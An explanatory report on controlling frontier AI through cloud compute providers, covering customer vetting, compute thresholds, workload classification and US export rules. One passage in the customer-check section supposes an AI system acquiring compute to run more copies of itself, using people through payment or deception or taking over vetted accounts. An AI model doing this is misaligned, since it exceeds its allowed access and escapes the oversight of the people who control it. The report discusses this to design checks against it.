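# Controlling frontier AI through cloud computing: vetted customers, secured training runs and app-store approval

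## What the proposal is and where it came from

The proposal is to control frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, through the companies that supply computing power. These compute providers, which give others or their own AI teams access to large numbers of AI chips, would vet the jobs that customers want to run. Only customers who meet a minimum security standard could run large training jobs. A model would also need approval before it runs, much as an app needs Apple's approval before it reaches the App Store.

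No government has adopted the whole scheme. US export law has covered part of the vetting rule since November 2026, while the minimum security standard and model approval remain proposals. The idea developed on an online forum and in AI policy research, and proposals from the two differ on how much of the world's computing the checkpoint should cover.

### Chips, clouds and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic inside AI models, mostly enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. Most AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which are also used for video games and scientific simulation. Several chips sit in one computer, or node, and linked nodes form a cluster. A data center houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling. Cloud companies rent these machines to customers over the internet. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues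 (2024) prefer the term "compute provider" to "cloud" because it also covers firms such as Meta, which run data centers mainly for themselves. Under a narrower definition, a company could escape the rules by calling its own use internal.

Training builds a model from data. The software has the model make predictions, measures the errors and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, then repeats the cycle a very large number of times. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model a little further on a smaller set of data. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without using the cluster that produced it.

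The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP. A 2023 US reporting rule applied to runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, has a rated peak of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format usual for training, but real training runs reach only a fraction of that. At 34% of the peak, a single H100 would need more than 9,000 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and finishing in 90 days would take about 38,000 of them. Heim and colleagues, also assuming 34% and 90 days, estimate around 60,000 chips. That is more than the rated peak implies, but both estimates are in the tens of thousands.

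Developers split the model and its data across those chips, which exchange intermediate results throughout the run, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. In 2024 Heim and colleagues argued that, with the technology of the time, large training runs needed chips in the same place on a very fast network. A frontier training run is therefore unusual even for a large provider, and few customers ask for the hardware it requires.

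### The forum exchange

The boldest version of the scheme comes from *Share AI safety ideas both crazy and not 2*, a 2025 thread on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The contributor who opened the thread argued that the usual approach to AI safety leaves a gap, because even if the leading companies make their own models safe, hackers, rogue states and armed forces can run other models on ordinary GPUs, which run whatever their owners load. The contributor wanted manufacturers to put block-lists of dangerous models into the chips' built-in software, or allow-lists if there were too many dangerous models to list. Later, new chips that return only text or images would replace the old ones. The contributor expected Nvidia to cooperate because replacing the world's GPUs would double its business.

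When another participant objected, the contributor laid out a range of options. The most radical was to destroy all GPUs and never make them again, which the contributor called unrealistic and undesirable. A milder option was to keep chips for games and simulations, while states outlawed AI and manufacturers built chips unable to run it. A third was to let chips run only models on a central allow-list. The contributor settled on placing every GPU in clouds controlled by international scientists, with users receiving only the output on whatever device they own. The contributor preferred clouds because hackers had broken the protections on iPhones and the Nintendo Switch, but the contributor knew of no comparable break-in at Google Docs, which runs on Google's own servers.

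The argument has some merit, because someone who owns a locked device can tamper with it for as long as they like, while a remote customer cannot. But clouds can be attacked too, and no engineering supports the claim in the thread that the plan would make AI completely safe. The objections in the same thread were better reasoned than the proposal. Nobody knows how to establish that a model is safe, even after its release. People have usually found ways around block-lists for software and websites. Other kinds of software also use matrix multiplication, the core operation of AI, so a provider renting out GPU time could not tell from the arithmetic what a customer was doing.

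The last objection holds for a single calculation but is weaker for a very large job, because a customer who uses tens of thousands of linked chips at a steady load for months leaves traces in the provider's billing and network data. The policy researchers based their version of the proposal on those traces.

### The policy research

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through a cloud. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out that American cloud companies had no duty to verify who their customers were before giving them access. They proposed borrowing the know-your-customer check from banking, where a bank must establish who a client is and, if the client is a company, who owns or controls it. Microsoft had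 already suggested something similar.

Egan and Heim's customer check would apply only above a compute threshold, which the government would revise as training methods improved. Providers would keep records, report customers who fit high-risk profiles set by the government, and refuse service to anyone it barred. Egan and Heim also had purposes beyond export control. Officials could use the same records to get early warning of a sudden advance in AI, and providers would be a natural place to check compliance with a later domestic safety law.

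In March 2024, Heim and colleagues extended this from checking customers' identities to four roles for the cloud provider. They drew on other industries where private firms already act as intermediaries between regulators and the people they regulate, such as airlines, which verify passengers' identities and deny boarding for certain violations. The table lists the four roles with the researchers' assessment of what was feasible in 2024.

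| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects buildings, hardware and networks against theft of weights and against disruption | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, not against well-resourced and persistent experts |
| Record keeper | Keeps data on which customer used how much compute | High; providers already collect most of it, largely for billing |
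| Verifier | Confirms who the customer is, what kind of job is running and how large it is | Likely for very large jobs; no way to confirm details of code or data without seeing them |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off access for a customer or a model | High for a customer's account; no way to single out a model without seeing code or data |

In practice, a provider would combine these roles. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a threshold. When a developer asks for a cluster large enough for such a run, the provider checks the developer's identity and asks for proof of notification. If the developer says it will train several small models rather than one large one, the provider compares that claim with how the machines are used, and can report a mismatch to the regulator or withhold the chips. Most records would stay with the provider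 unless the authorities had legal grounds to request them. Regular reporting would cover only selected cases, such as very large training runs.

The enforcement row of the table matters most for app-store approval. A provider can already shut off a customer's account, but to refuse a particular model, it must know which model the customer has loaded. In 2024, a provider could learn that only by inspecting the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues expected that special hardware might one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. They presented their work as a conceptual model and said it was not a blueprint ready for adoption.

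### A strong version and a weak one

One source describes the strongest version of the proposal, in which every GPU is in a supervised cloud and no model runs without approval. The other describes the weakest, in which cloud providers check only very large jobs.

Heim and colleagues had in mind customers whose computing jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists whose views do not commit the United Nations, describes a similar design. Under it, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would confirm the notification before granting access to the chips. Governments could later turn this into a licensing system that requires developers to register before using any large-scale compute.

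The weak version imposes little burden because it affects so few customers. Nearly all of them are companies, which reduces the privacy problem because data protection law mostly protects individuals. But a provider that looks only at very large jobs will not notice someone running a finished model on a few chips, or fine-tuning one for a harmful purpose.

The strong version would catch such uses, but it would require far more. Governments would have to collect the GPUs that people and companies already own. The forum contributor imagined deadlines, remote disabling of old chips and police seizure. Someone would have to judge every model, even a student's experiment. States that distrust each other would also have to hand over their computing to one international body. The contributor did not explain why they would agree to that, and it is hard to think of a reason.

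The three-rule scheme draws on both versions. Vetting and a security minimum need to cover only the very large jobs. Approval of every model needs something close to the strong version, unless the approval rule is also limited to models above a certain size or capability. A government could therefore adopt the first two rules without requiring approval.

### Why control access and not sales

All these versions control AI through compute, and the scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board give five reasons for doing so. Frontier AI requires compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physical and hard to overlook. Chips can be withheld from someone, whereas data and algorithms spread by copying. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of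 the most advanced AI chips.

A government could act on these general arguments for controlling compute by restricting chip sales. Egan and Heim went further and proposed controlling access to computing power through the cloud. Once a government permits the export of a chip, it cannot recall the chip or control how the owner uses it. Buyers can also combine small, individually harmless purchases into one large cluster. A cloud provider, by contrast, already measures its customers' use for billing and can reduce or stop it at any time. Governments can also tighten or relax the rules as risks change, without having to recover hardware. For these reasons, Egan and Heim advised against a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds. They thought a ban would push Chinese firms towards domestic suppliers, where the United States could not monitor their use.

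The argument assumes that someone monitors cloud use, but for several years no one was required to. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary on US export rules, reports that after the United States tightened controls on chip exports to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips, as data centers were built there to sell computing time to Chinese companies. Firms that could not legally buy the most advanced chips appeared free to rent them. In this respect, cloud access without customer checks was weaker than a control on sales, because it let firms get around the control that already existed.

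A provider can end a training run halfway or stop hosting a model, but closing the account does not recover finished weights that the customer has already taken. The advantage of access over sales is therefore greatest before and during training.

### What is law and what is still a proposal

The vetting rule has come furthest. Before November 2026, the US Commerce Department held that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider shipped nothing to the user. The department's new remote access rule restricts the renting out of advanced chips abroad to companies based in China and other listed countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as a significant policy shift. The rule is an export control that applies to customers based on their country and ownership, not on whether their training jobs are safe.

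An earlier measure, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, came closer to the weak version. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and directed the Commerce Department to make providers identify and report foreign customers who trained models of that size. Heim and colleagues noted that even then, no explicit authority required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later do harm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

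The minimum security standard has weakened. The AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for chip exports, required officials to weigh the security requirements a recipient had agreed to, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The Commerce Department had declined to enforce that rule before the remote access rule rescinded it.

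Model approval exists only as an improvised intervention. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Washington forced the AI company Anthropic to disable its two most powerful models three days after their launch, over a disputed method of getting past their safeguards. *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) reported on 1 July that access had returned after a White House cyber review. Officials acted after release and against a single developer, whereas the scheme would have compute providers refuse any unapproved model from the start. That idea has so far appeared only in forum posts. *What if we enforced AI model safety at the level of GPUs*, written after the Anthropic episode, proposes that chips refuse to load a model without a safety certificate, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to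 determine reliably that a model is safe.

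## Deciding which jobs are large enough to check, and recognising them

Both the vetting rule and the security minimum need a line between very large jobs and all the others. Governments have mostly drawn it with a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies. Compute is appealing as a measure because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will take before renting the chips, while a model's abilities can't be tested until it exists. In *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, a commentary on customer-identification rules that the US Commerce Department proposed under order 14110, Fist saw no other workable way to define a model's capabilities in advance.

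### The lines that governments have drawn

The table lists the main thresholds. The last column converts each one into a number of Nvidia H100 chips to make them comparable, assuming 990 trillion operations a second per chip and, for the training totals, a 90-day run at 40% of that speed.

| Rule | Line | Status | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP in training | In force | About 3,250 |
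| US order 14110, general models | 10²⁶ FLOP in training | Revoked January 2025 | About 32,500 |
| US order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ FLOP in training | Revoked January 2025 | About 33 |
| US order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second at peak | Revoked January 2025 | About 101,000 |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP in training | Enacted | About 32,500 |
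| US remote access rule | 12 million TPP | In effect | 758 |

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with compute above its threshold poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The American thresholds, at 10²⁶ operations, are ten times higher. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, frontier developers' training runs will grow tenfold in about 20 months.

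None of these numbers marks a known point of danger. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a threshold of 10²⁶ as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) found nothing in the machine learning literature to suggest that models above that threshold were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The order's separate threshold for clusters was also loose. A cluster of 32,500 H100s could finish a reportable training run in 90 days, but its owner would not have had to report the cluster itself, because its speed was less than a third of the threshold. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the threshold would not catch every cluster capable of frontier training.

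The remote access rule instead sets its threshold by how fast the available chips are, whatever the length of the job. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the threshold applies to the capacity of one data center, or of several linked ones that share computing resources or jobs. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that provides more than this capacity to companies based in China or the other listed countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026).

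The unit, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. At that rate, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the 12 million threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a similar estimate of about 750 chips.

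### From chips to FLOP

Speed becomes a training total only when multiplied by time:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the job achieves. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or from each other. For 758 H100s at 40% utilisation over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the calculation is:

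758 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is under a quarter of the EU threshold. The same chips would need about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The remote access rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the training thresholds do. This fits its purpose. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing chip controls. A safety rule that used the same line would cover many customers who could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

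Egan and Heim wanted the threshold for their customer check set in total operations because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. In the example, the bill for 758 H100s over 90 days shows about 1.64 million chip-hours. Heim and colleagues call the conversion compute accounting and distinguish a theoretical estimate from an empirical one. The theoretical estimate uses only the bill and an assumed utilisation. At 100% utilisation, the chips in the example could perform at most 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations on 16-bit numbers, so the provider can rule out a run of 10²⁵ without examining what the customer did.

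The H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and some developers use 8-bit numbers for much of their training. The chip's TPP hardly changes, because the shorter length offsets the higher speed, but the possible FLOP total doubles. The ceiling in the example rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the provider can no longer rule out a run above the EU line. A threshold in plain FLOP therefore needs a rule for how to count operations on shorter numbers.

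The empirical estimate uses measurements from the machines, such as the chips' own counts of executed instructions, data moving in and out of memory, traffic between nodes, and power draw. Power draw does not rise in proportion to the arithmetic done, so the provider has to calibrate power readings for each type of chip. Utilisation figures can also mislead. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of AI's power demands, reports that utilisation in training often approaches 80%, twice the figure in the example. The two figures probably measure different things, since a chip can be busy 80% of the time and still complete only 40% of the arithmetic it could do at its peak. A provider that put the busy time into the formula would double the estimated size of the run.

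Both estimates give an upper limit on the size of any single job, because the customer may have split the chips among several jobs. Twenty small training runs and one large one can produce the same bill. To tell them apart, the provider has to find out what kind of job is running.

### What a provider can see

Workload classification is the attempt to infer what kind of job is running from its outward signs. Heim and colleagues sort the information into levels, from data every provider holds to data providers normally never see.

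A provider can start with its billing data, which cover the type and number of chips, the network that connects them and the hours of use. Customers can hardly falsify these data, because the provider is recording what it sells them. A customer with 20,000 H100s on a high-speed network is, in Fist's words, "probably not hosting a fashion blog". At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, well over the EU threshold but below the American one. Billing data therefore show which customers could carry out a large training run, but not which ones are doing so.

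The next level is the whole cluster, including its power draw and network traffic. In frontier training, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns that depend on how the developer has split up the model. Little traffic passes to or from the internet during the run, whereas a cluster serving a chatbot receives questions and returns answers all day. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that demand for inference varies at random, while training keeps thousands of chips near their rated power for several days to several months, although the draw can fall towards the idle level within seconds and recover just as fast.

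Inside each node, the provider can measure how busy the processor cores are and how quickly data move through the chip's memory. Some providers already collect these figures to find faults and improve their service, but others would need to start. If a customer rents a bare machine and installs all the software, the provider may have no program inside it to take these measurements, though it still runs the network and can measure the power supply.

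The last level is the customer's code, data and training settings. Seeing these would answer most questions, but providers normally avoid accessing them by design, and Heim and colleagues considered direct access unacceptable. For now, providers have to rely on what they can observe from outside.

In one example procedure, the provider first lists the hardware configurations it sells that could train a frontier model efficiently. The list may be short, as providers tend to specialise. The provider then collects measurements from known jobs on those configurations and uses them to set simple thresholds or train a classifier, a program that sorts new jobs by their resemblance to old ones. When a customer requests one of the listed configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what the machines are for. The classifier compares the answer with the measurements, and staff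 follow up where its confidence is low.

In interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, six commercial providers, large and small, told Heim and colleagues that they often collected cluster and node data to understand customers' jobs and improve their service. The classifier would need regular maintenance because new chips and training methods change the patterns it has learned to recognise.

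### How well classification works

Heim and colleagues' evidence in 2024 came mainly from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains node-level measurements from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. Classifiers trained on the data reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model architectures.

Heim and colleagues gave three reasons for doubting that a commercial provider would do as well. Researchers had generated most of the labelled examples in this field by running the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. The studies covered few hardware configurations and scales. An error rate of 5% might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Applying a training threshold also requires telling training from inference, which is a different task from telling model architectures apart.

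*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether training can be recognised from nine readings that Nvidia chips routinely report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Taking each reading once a second does not measurably slow the job and reveals nothing of its code or data. The dataset holds 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, covering training, inference and other work such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier using these readings separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other jobs.

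This answers part of the doubt about varied hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on one model of data-center chip and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90%. Classifiers trained on consumer graphics cards often fell below 50% on data-center chips, which supports the advice to collect examples on the hardware the provider rents out. The doubt about scale remains, because the largest machine in the study had eight GPUs and the whole collection amounts to about 117 GPU-hours, less than a cluster of 30,000 chips uses in 15 seconds.

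Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, because an operator who controls the software could fake the chip's own readings. They recorded 930 five-second traces, sampled ten million times a second, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, counting an idle chip. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. An inspector could own such a probe and would not have to trust the operator, but someone would have to install and guard it inside the data center. The result also comes from only one chip and from models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards.

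A frontier cluster's power draw might be easier to interpret than a single chip's, because tens of thousands of processors repeat the same cycle together. It might also be harder if the inspector can measure only the building's total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this problem mathematically by adding together the power drawn by one dominant training run, several smaller training runs and several fine-tuning jobs, all behind a single meter. The comparison case is the same data center with inference in place of the dominant run. The smaller runs repeat at rates within the same range as the large one, so a rhythm in the total does not by itself prove that a very large run is under way.

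### The matrix-multiplication objection

These experiments are relevant to the forum objection that a provider cannot tell what a matrix multiplication is for. A job is a long series of operations whose order and timing depend on the kind of work.

Each turn of the training cycle has three phases. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction. In the backward pass, the software works out how much each weight contributed to the error. In the optimizer update, it adjusts the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and uses correspondingly more energy. Gargiulo and Kulp found the optimizer update even more revealing, because the chip draws less power during this phase and leaves a recognisable dip in the power trace. They expect memory speed to limit this phase more than arithmetic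 speed, which would explain the dip.

A provider can often tell that a customer is training a model, but may not be able to tell what the model will do. Two developers could train models of the same size and design, one on chemistry textbooks and the other on methods for making nerve agents, and the power traces might look alike. Workload classification can therefore support a rule about large training runs, but not app-store approval, because it does not identify the model.

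### False alarms

Even at 95% or 98% accuracy, a classifier's practical value depends on how rare frontier runs are. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are frontier training runs, and its classifier is right 95% of the time for both groups. It catches 19 of the 20 frontier runs but also flags 499 of the other 9,980 jobs, so fewer than one in 25 flagged jobs is a frontier run.

Better classifiers help, but they can still produce mostly false alarms when only one job in 500 is frontier training. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the provider would on average catch almost all 20 frontier training jobs, but would also flag about 305 others. In their own data, 97% of the flagged runs were training, largely because training made up 867 of the 1,404 runs.

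Watching a job for longer may not help much either. Lengthening the window from 5 seconds to 30 raised accuracy only from 98.15% to 98.21%. Some other jobs probably look like training every time they are measured, so the provider couldn't correct these errors by repeating the measurement and taking the majority verdict, as it could with random errors.

The remedy is to filter by size first. Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 jobs use enough linked chips for a frontier run, and that these include all 20 real frontier runs. A classifier with 95% accuracy would then flag 19 of the 20 real runs and 4 of the other 80 jobs, so 19 of its 23 flags would be correct. Accuracy would probably drop somewhat in practice, since the other very large jobs resemble frontier training more than a small rendering job does. But with only 100 customers, the provider can ask each for a declaration and use the classifier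 to check the answers.

A flag also need not lead to a report, because the provider can first ask the customer to explain the job, as a bank does with an unusual payment. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, so its user can choose how high that must be to raise a flag. A regulator searching for secret training might accept many false alarms, while a provider worried about upsetting its customers would want fewer. The scheme should therefore select jobs mainly from billing data and use classification to test a customer's account of a large job, since classification makes too many errors to justify condemning anyone.

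### What a training threshold misses

Even a perfect measurement of training compute would miss some powerful systems, because compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and an increasingly poor one.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and an unchanged American threshold would no longer cover it. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As compute gets cheaper, ordinary companies begin to train models above the line while the frontier moves far beyond it. To prevent this, SB 1047 covered only models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. The regular revisions that Egan and Heim proposed would help if officials had the expertise to keep up. Shortly before order 14110, the technology blog Interconnected doubted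 that anyone could set a workable line at all while training costs were falling so fast.

Another reason is reinforcement learning after pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer's training program adjusts the weights to favour what worked. When governments first proposed compute thresholds, people usually assumed that pre-training took about 99% of the compute. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20% and expected the share to grow. California's SB 53 deals with this by counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

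Even when the extra compute is counted, compute remains an unreliable guide to capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at the time in mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10²⁶ operations. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in the same subjects.

Reinforcement learning could also confuse the classifiers. The model attempts tasks, which is inference, and is then adjusted based on the results, which is training, so an honest developer's cluster would alternate between the two patterns. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded full fine-tuning and two variants of it but no reinforcement learning, so their result may not apply there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable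 boundary for regulation.

Heavy inference is the third gap. A reasoning model often gives better answers when it has more time to compute, and a developer can run hundreds of copies on parts of the same problem. None of that adds to the training total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask why hundreds of small models working together should count as less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less compute to train. Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme, though they thought oversight of it might become useful later. A limit on capacity, like the one in the remote access rule, does cover inference, because 758 chips count towards it whether they are training a model or running a finished one. But it also covers a great deal of harmless use.

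Lawmakers also have to define training compute, and the difficult cases are common. Large runs often fail and restart from a saved copy. Developers use existing models to generate training data for new ones. Some hope to build models that keep learning while people use them. Whether the law counts each of these affects what the provider must measure. For example, a bill in chip-hours includes every failed attempt. If the law excludes those attempts, the provider's figure will exceed the developer's even when both are honest, which makes comparing the two figures less useful for exposing false declarations.

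### Regulating companies instead of single runs

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that frontier rules should apply to large AI developers as companies. In their sample wording, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could use spending on compute instead.

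Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank can make a safe product risky overnight by managing it badly. An AI developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. A rule for the whole company could cover these risks, which a rule for single training runs would miss. Spending is also easier for a legislature to follow than training methods, and a high enough spending threshold exempts start-ups. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

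The argument is persuasive about who should have legal duties, but it helps compute providers less. A provider does not know what a customer spends on research, particularly if the customer also rents from competitors or owns data centers. A spending rule could also miss a cheap but dangerous project. Efficiency gains weaken spending thresholds as well as compute thresholds, because a company that needs less compute also spends less. A newcomer with a secret project would also be unlikely to disclose that it planned to spend $1 billion.

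The two approaches can work together, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-based rules to be the only kind. SB 53 already combines them. It covers developers that train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the heavier duties apply only to those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The cloud scheme could sensibly place lasting duties, such as security and risk management, on large developers as companies, and keep a compute threshold for deciding when the provider should ask questions. An unknown firm renting 30,000 linked chips would then attract attention through its bill, whatever it had told the government about its spending.

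## Checking who the customer is

Once a large bill has drawn attention to a customer, the provider has to find out who is behind the account. A count of 30,000 linked chips doesn't show whether the customer is a well-known AI company or a firm registered last month to sign the lease. Egan and Heim proposed the know-your-customer checks that banks already carry out. The US government has since tried several versions. The one now in force for rented compute depends on where a customer's parent company is based and requires almost no information about what the customer is building.

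### The steps of a check

A bank's check starts with the client's identity and can end in refusal. Each step has a counterpart for compute.

| Step | At a bank | At a compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Inspects a passport or company registration | Does the same before granting access to a large cluster |
| Beneficial owner | Names the people who own or control the client | Traces the ownership chain to the final parent company and the people behind it |
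| Purpose | Asks what the account is for and where the money comes from | Asks what the job is and why it needs so many chips |
| Risk rating | Scores the client by country, business and owners | Adds the size of the job and any match with the government's risk profiles |
| Records | Keeps identity papers and transactions for several years | Keeps identity papers and chip-hours |
| Report | Tells the authorities about suspicious activity | Tells the authorities about high-risk customers |
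| Refusal | Declines or closes the account | Withholds the chips or stops the job |

Identifying the client's owners takes the most work, because the client may be a company that other companies own. American banking rules have required banks to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the client, directly or through other companies, plus one person who runs it. Someone with 60% of a holding company that owns half of the client has an indirect stake of 30%, so the bank must identify them. If the holding company owned only 40% of the client, that person's stake would be 24%, just below the threshold. For compute, control probably matters more than ownership, since the person who directs a training run can obtain the weights whatever their stake.

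The provider can check the customer's stated purpose against the chip-hours used and what it can see of the job from outside. A customer who rents chips for video rendering and then runs them at a steady load for two months would need to explain the mismatch. How far the provider pursues such questions depends on the customer's risk rating. A long-established laboratory might only have to sign a declaration, while a new company with unclear ownership might have to produce accounts and make its engineers available for a call.

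Banks face penalties for missing a suspicious client but rarely for reporting an innocent one, so they file millions of reports a year in the United States alone, and officials can read only some of them closely. Egan and Heim's scheme should avoid much of this over-reporting, because few customers would exceed its compute threshold and need checking. But the government's risk profiles would be hard to write, because there is no record of dangerous AI training like the decades of known fraud and money laundering that bank staff can compare payments with.

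Egan and Heim also considered that an AI system might try to obtain compute, perhaps to run more copies of itself. A small cloud account usually requires little more than an email address and a means of payment, and software could acquire both. A check that required a named human owner would be harder to pass. The system could still get someone to pose as the owner, through payment or deception, or take over the account of a customer who had already passed. The provider would therefore have to repeat the check whenever an account's use changed sharply, say from 50 chips to 5,000.

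### The 2024 proposal for American clouds

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to carry out such checks on their foreign customers. The identity checks were based on an order about cyberattacks that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the provisions on AI training on Biden's order 14110.

Each provider would have run a written customer identification program, collecting foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and identifying their beneficial owners. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have reported it to the department. The department could also have restricted or banned accounts from particular countries or people.

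The proposal was broader than Egan and Heim's because its identity check had no compute threshold, so a foreign student renting one small server would have gone through it. But it required less of American customers, who had only to show that they were American, however large the job. The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but appears never to have issued a final rule. Trump's revocation of order 14110 removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order in force.

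### Customer checks as a condition of buying chips

The government has done more through export licenses, where it can require foreign buyers to check their own customers as a condition of receiving chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have done this worldwide. Issued in January 2025, it combined license exceptions for some buyers with an updated status called Data Center Validated End User, which lets an approved data center operator receive chips without a license for each shipment. Operators with that status would have had security duties, some starting only in January 2026 (JD Supra, 2025). Smaller buyers faced a lighter check, and each could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a license, which the White House estimated at the time to be roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs.

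The rule therefore controlled customers as well as setting caps for countries. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody learned whether the validated status would have kept out the customers it was meant to.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made customer checks a condition of selling certain chips to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licenses for these sales and had them judge each application separately. The change opened the way for Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory and about the same arithmetic speed. The Chinese buyer must check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Other conditions include testing of the chips by a third party and a cap on volume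 at 50% of what the seller supplies to American customers.

These conditions require a company in China to police its own tenants for the US government, but American officials have few means of inspecting a data center there to check that it does. The volume cap and the testing are easier to enforce because both apply before the seller hands over the chips.

### What triggers the remote access rule

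BIS announced the remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while BIS takes comments that could change it. BIS describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

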